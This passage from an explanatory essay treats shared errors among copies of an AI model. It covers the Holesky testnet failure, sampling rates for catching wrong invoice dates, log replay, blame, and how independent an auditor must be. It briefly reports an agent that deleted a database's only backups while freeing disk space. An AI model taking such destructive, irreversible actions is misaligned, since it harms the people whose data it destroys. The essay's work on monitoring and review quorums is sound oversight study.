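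Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) records that only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain three days after the upgrade. The developers agreed to try a mass slashing, in which operators would turn off their slashing protection and vote on the valid chain at the same time, accepting the penalties in the hope of reaching two-thirds of the stake. One developer objected that this needed "too much coordination". Another participant said that nobody would accept it on the main network, where it would mean slashing most of the staked ether. Under the correlation penalty, each slashed validator there would lose its whole deposit.

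The attempt failed to reach two-thirds. Beiko and Havel report that the network recovered on 10 March, after two weeks in which developers improved their software and persuaded more operators to join the valid chain. By then so many validators were waiting to leave that the queue would take about a year and a half to clear. Developers could no longer test everything they needed to on Holesky, so they replaced it with a new network, Hoodi.

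Slashing therefore contributed little to the recovery, and the protections against it made recovery harder. Tracing the shared cause was much more useful. The Besu team recommended that clients use a standard configuration and stop with an error when a setting is missing, instead of using a default. Developers began work on a way to compare clients' settings before an upgrade, and ChainSafe decided to spread its validators equally across all five execution clients. Operators may have been less careful on a test network than they would be with real money at stake, so the main network might not have failed so badly. But the slashing rules would have treated a validator returning to the valid chain the same way there.

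### What a log can still do

A log can't reveal a shared error without outside information, but it preserves the evidence until that information arrives. Suppose the date problem makes 1% of the invoice system's outputs wrong, and all three copies make the same mistake each time. The company checks one output in 500, chosen at random, by asking the supplier for the correct date.

The chance that an output is both wrong and checked is 1/100 × 1/500, or 1 in 50,000. On average, the company will catch its first error after 50,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong and only about 100 have been checked. A vote among the copies would detect none of these errors, because the copies agree on all 500 wrong answers.

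The company has a 5% chance of catching nothing in the first 150,000 outputs, about 1,500 of which would be wrong.

More generally, let ε be the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the share that somebody checks, and *d* the probability that a check notices an error when there is one. Then, on average:

- the first catch comes after 1/(ε*sd*) outputs;
- the number of wrong outputs by then is 1/(*sd*).

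The error rate ε doesn't appear in the second formula. A rarer error takes longer to find, but the system produces the same number of wrong outputs, on average, before somebody finds it. The company can choose its sampling rate by deciding how many wrong outputs it can accept, even if it doesn't know how often its model is wrong. Checking one output in 50 would reduce the average from 500 wrong outputs to 50, but would require ten times as many checks.

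To check whether a wrong date is an isolated slip, an investigator can feed the logged invoice to several fresh copies. If they all return 3 April, the cause is probably something they share. The investigator can then rerun the invoice with a different prompt, older weights, or corrected data, changing one at a time to see which produces the right date. Although replay could not detect the error, it can help find the cause once somebody knows the answer is wrong.

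The company can then fix the problem, run the corrected system on all 50,000 logged invoices, and have someone review each invoice where the new answer differs from the old one. This check should find most of the 500 wrong dates, along with some invoices where the new answer is the mistaken one. Without a log, the company would know about one late payment and have no way to find the other 499 wrong dates.

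This only works if the log contains enough to rerun each case, including the input, the prompt and the exact version of the model. ChainSafe had a similar problem with the other bug in its software, which appeared rarely and only on some nodes. Finding the cause required copies of the node's data from before and after the failure, which the software didn't save by default. ChainSafe has since changed the software to save them automatically when a failure occurs.

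Finding the affected outputs is also much less valuable when nobody can undo them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free up disk space on a database server. It finds a folder of backups named "active", takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which were the only copies that could restore the database. The agent had permission to run the command, and a log would record it accurately, but only after the data was gone.

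### Repair instead of deterrence

Accountability can deter an operator who has something to lose, but a copy of a model has no deposit, contract or reputation of its own. If the company shuts down a copy that misread a date and starts another from the same weights, the new copy will misread dates too. Expelling the faulty copies, as some voting protocols do, would leave no reliable copy to continue with. Retraining a model on its failures works by changing the weights, as a patch changes a program, though it may look like punishment.

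One advantage of shared faults is that a single repair can fix every copy at once. The developer can retrain the model, or the company can correct the prompt or return to an earlier version. The company can then deal with the faulty version's outputs by telling suppliers which payments were late and correcting those still to come. As happened on Holesky, this cleanup can take far longer than the repair.

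A repair can also introduce new shared errors, and an earlier version of a model will have its own errors. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu recommend testing a group of validators on tasks with known answers before relying on its votes. The test results would normally expire after 30 days, or immediately if any validator's weights changed. Until somebody repeated the tests, the system would require more votes or refer decisions to a person.

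Penalties can still influence the people who build and use the model. Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility by defining a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before acting. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

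Suppose the developer of the invoice model thought there was a 2% chance it would misread American dates. If the model did misread them, releasing it would have a responsibility of 1 for the late payments, so the developer's degree of blame is 0.02. But Chockler and Halpern add that a court may consider what a person should have known. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect. If a routine test would have led the developer to put the chance at 60%, the developer's degree of blame by this standard is 0.6.

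The company using the model also chose to treat three copies as three separate opinions. On Holesky, the people who wrote the specification left out an address, three teams failed to notice, and operators such as ChainSafe ran all their validators on one client. None of them intended harm, but a better decision by any of these groups might have prevented or limited it.

Evidence of deviation becomes useful again if people have duties that an auditor can check. A contract could require the company to verify one output in 500, or forbid it from relying only on copies of the same model. If the company skipped the checks, it would have broken a rule even though no copy had. An auditor using *AUDITA* could then work out whether the missing check would have prevented the harm. The evidence would come from test results in He and Yu's system, which signs a record of which models it tested, on what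 kind of task, and when the results expire.

### How independent must the auditor be?

An auditor doesn't have to be different from the copies in every way, but it must not share the particular cause that it is looking for:

| Shared cause | A check that would miss it | A check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the software that runs the model | Another server with the same software | The same weights on other, trusted software |
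| Flaw in the weights | An exact replay | A different model, or the real outcome |
| Misleading prompt | A different model with the same prompt | A person who reads the original request |
| Corrupted data | Any model that reads the same data | A separate source for the same facts |
| Gap in the specification | Another program written from it | A test against the real system |

For example, a trusted copy with identical weights could have exposed the Anthropic bug that put Thai and Chinese characters into English replies, but it couldn't expose the date problem, because the copy's weights contain it too.

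Separate data sources matter just as much when the auditor is a different model. In their work on independent quorums, He and Yu suggest that reviewers deciding whether to shut down a copy of a database should check network traffic, service heartbeats, and the database's transaction log. If one of these is out of date, the others may show that the database is still in use.

There is some evidence that varied reviewers catch more. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu tested a system in which models from different families reviewed proposed changes to computer systems, each in a role such as security auditor or database administrator. In tests based on 500 scenarios, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the group approved 0.3%. The improvement can't be attributed to the variety of models alone, because the group's members had different weights and some could veto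 a change. The results also exclude ambiguous scenarios, where reviewers would probably do worse. He and Yu advise assuming, when there is no better evidence, that errors by reviewers from the same model family are highly correlated and may even always coincide.

An auditor's independence is also something the company can measure. It can collect 200 invoices that its copies are known to misread and see how many of the errors the auditor notices. This gives an estimate of *d*. With one output in 500 checked, the effect on the invoice system would be:

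| Errors the auditor notices, out of 200 | *d* | Average number of wrong outputs before the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 500 |
| 180 | 0.9 | 556 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 0 | No catch |

An auditor that reads dates the same way belongs in the bottom row, however many outputs it checks. An auditor made by another company but trained on similar text might belong in any row, and knowing who made it isn't enough to determine which.

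The auditor also has to support its findings with evidence others can verify, such as the contract with the supplier. Otherwise its verdict is just one more answer alongside those of the three copies. The test can only include errors that somebody has already found, so an auditor that detects all 200 may still share undiscovered mistakes with the copies.
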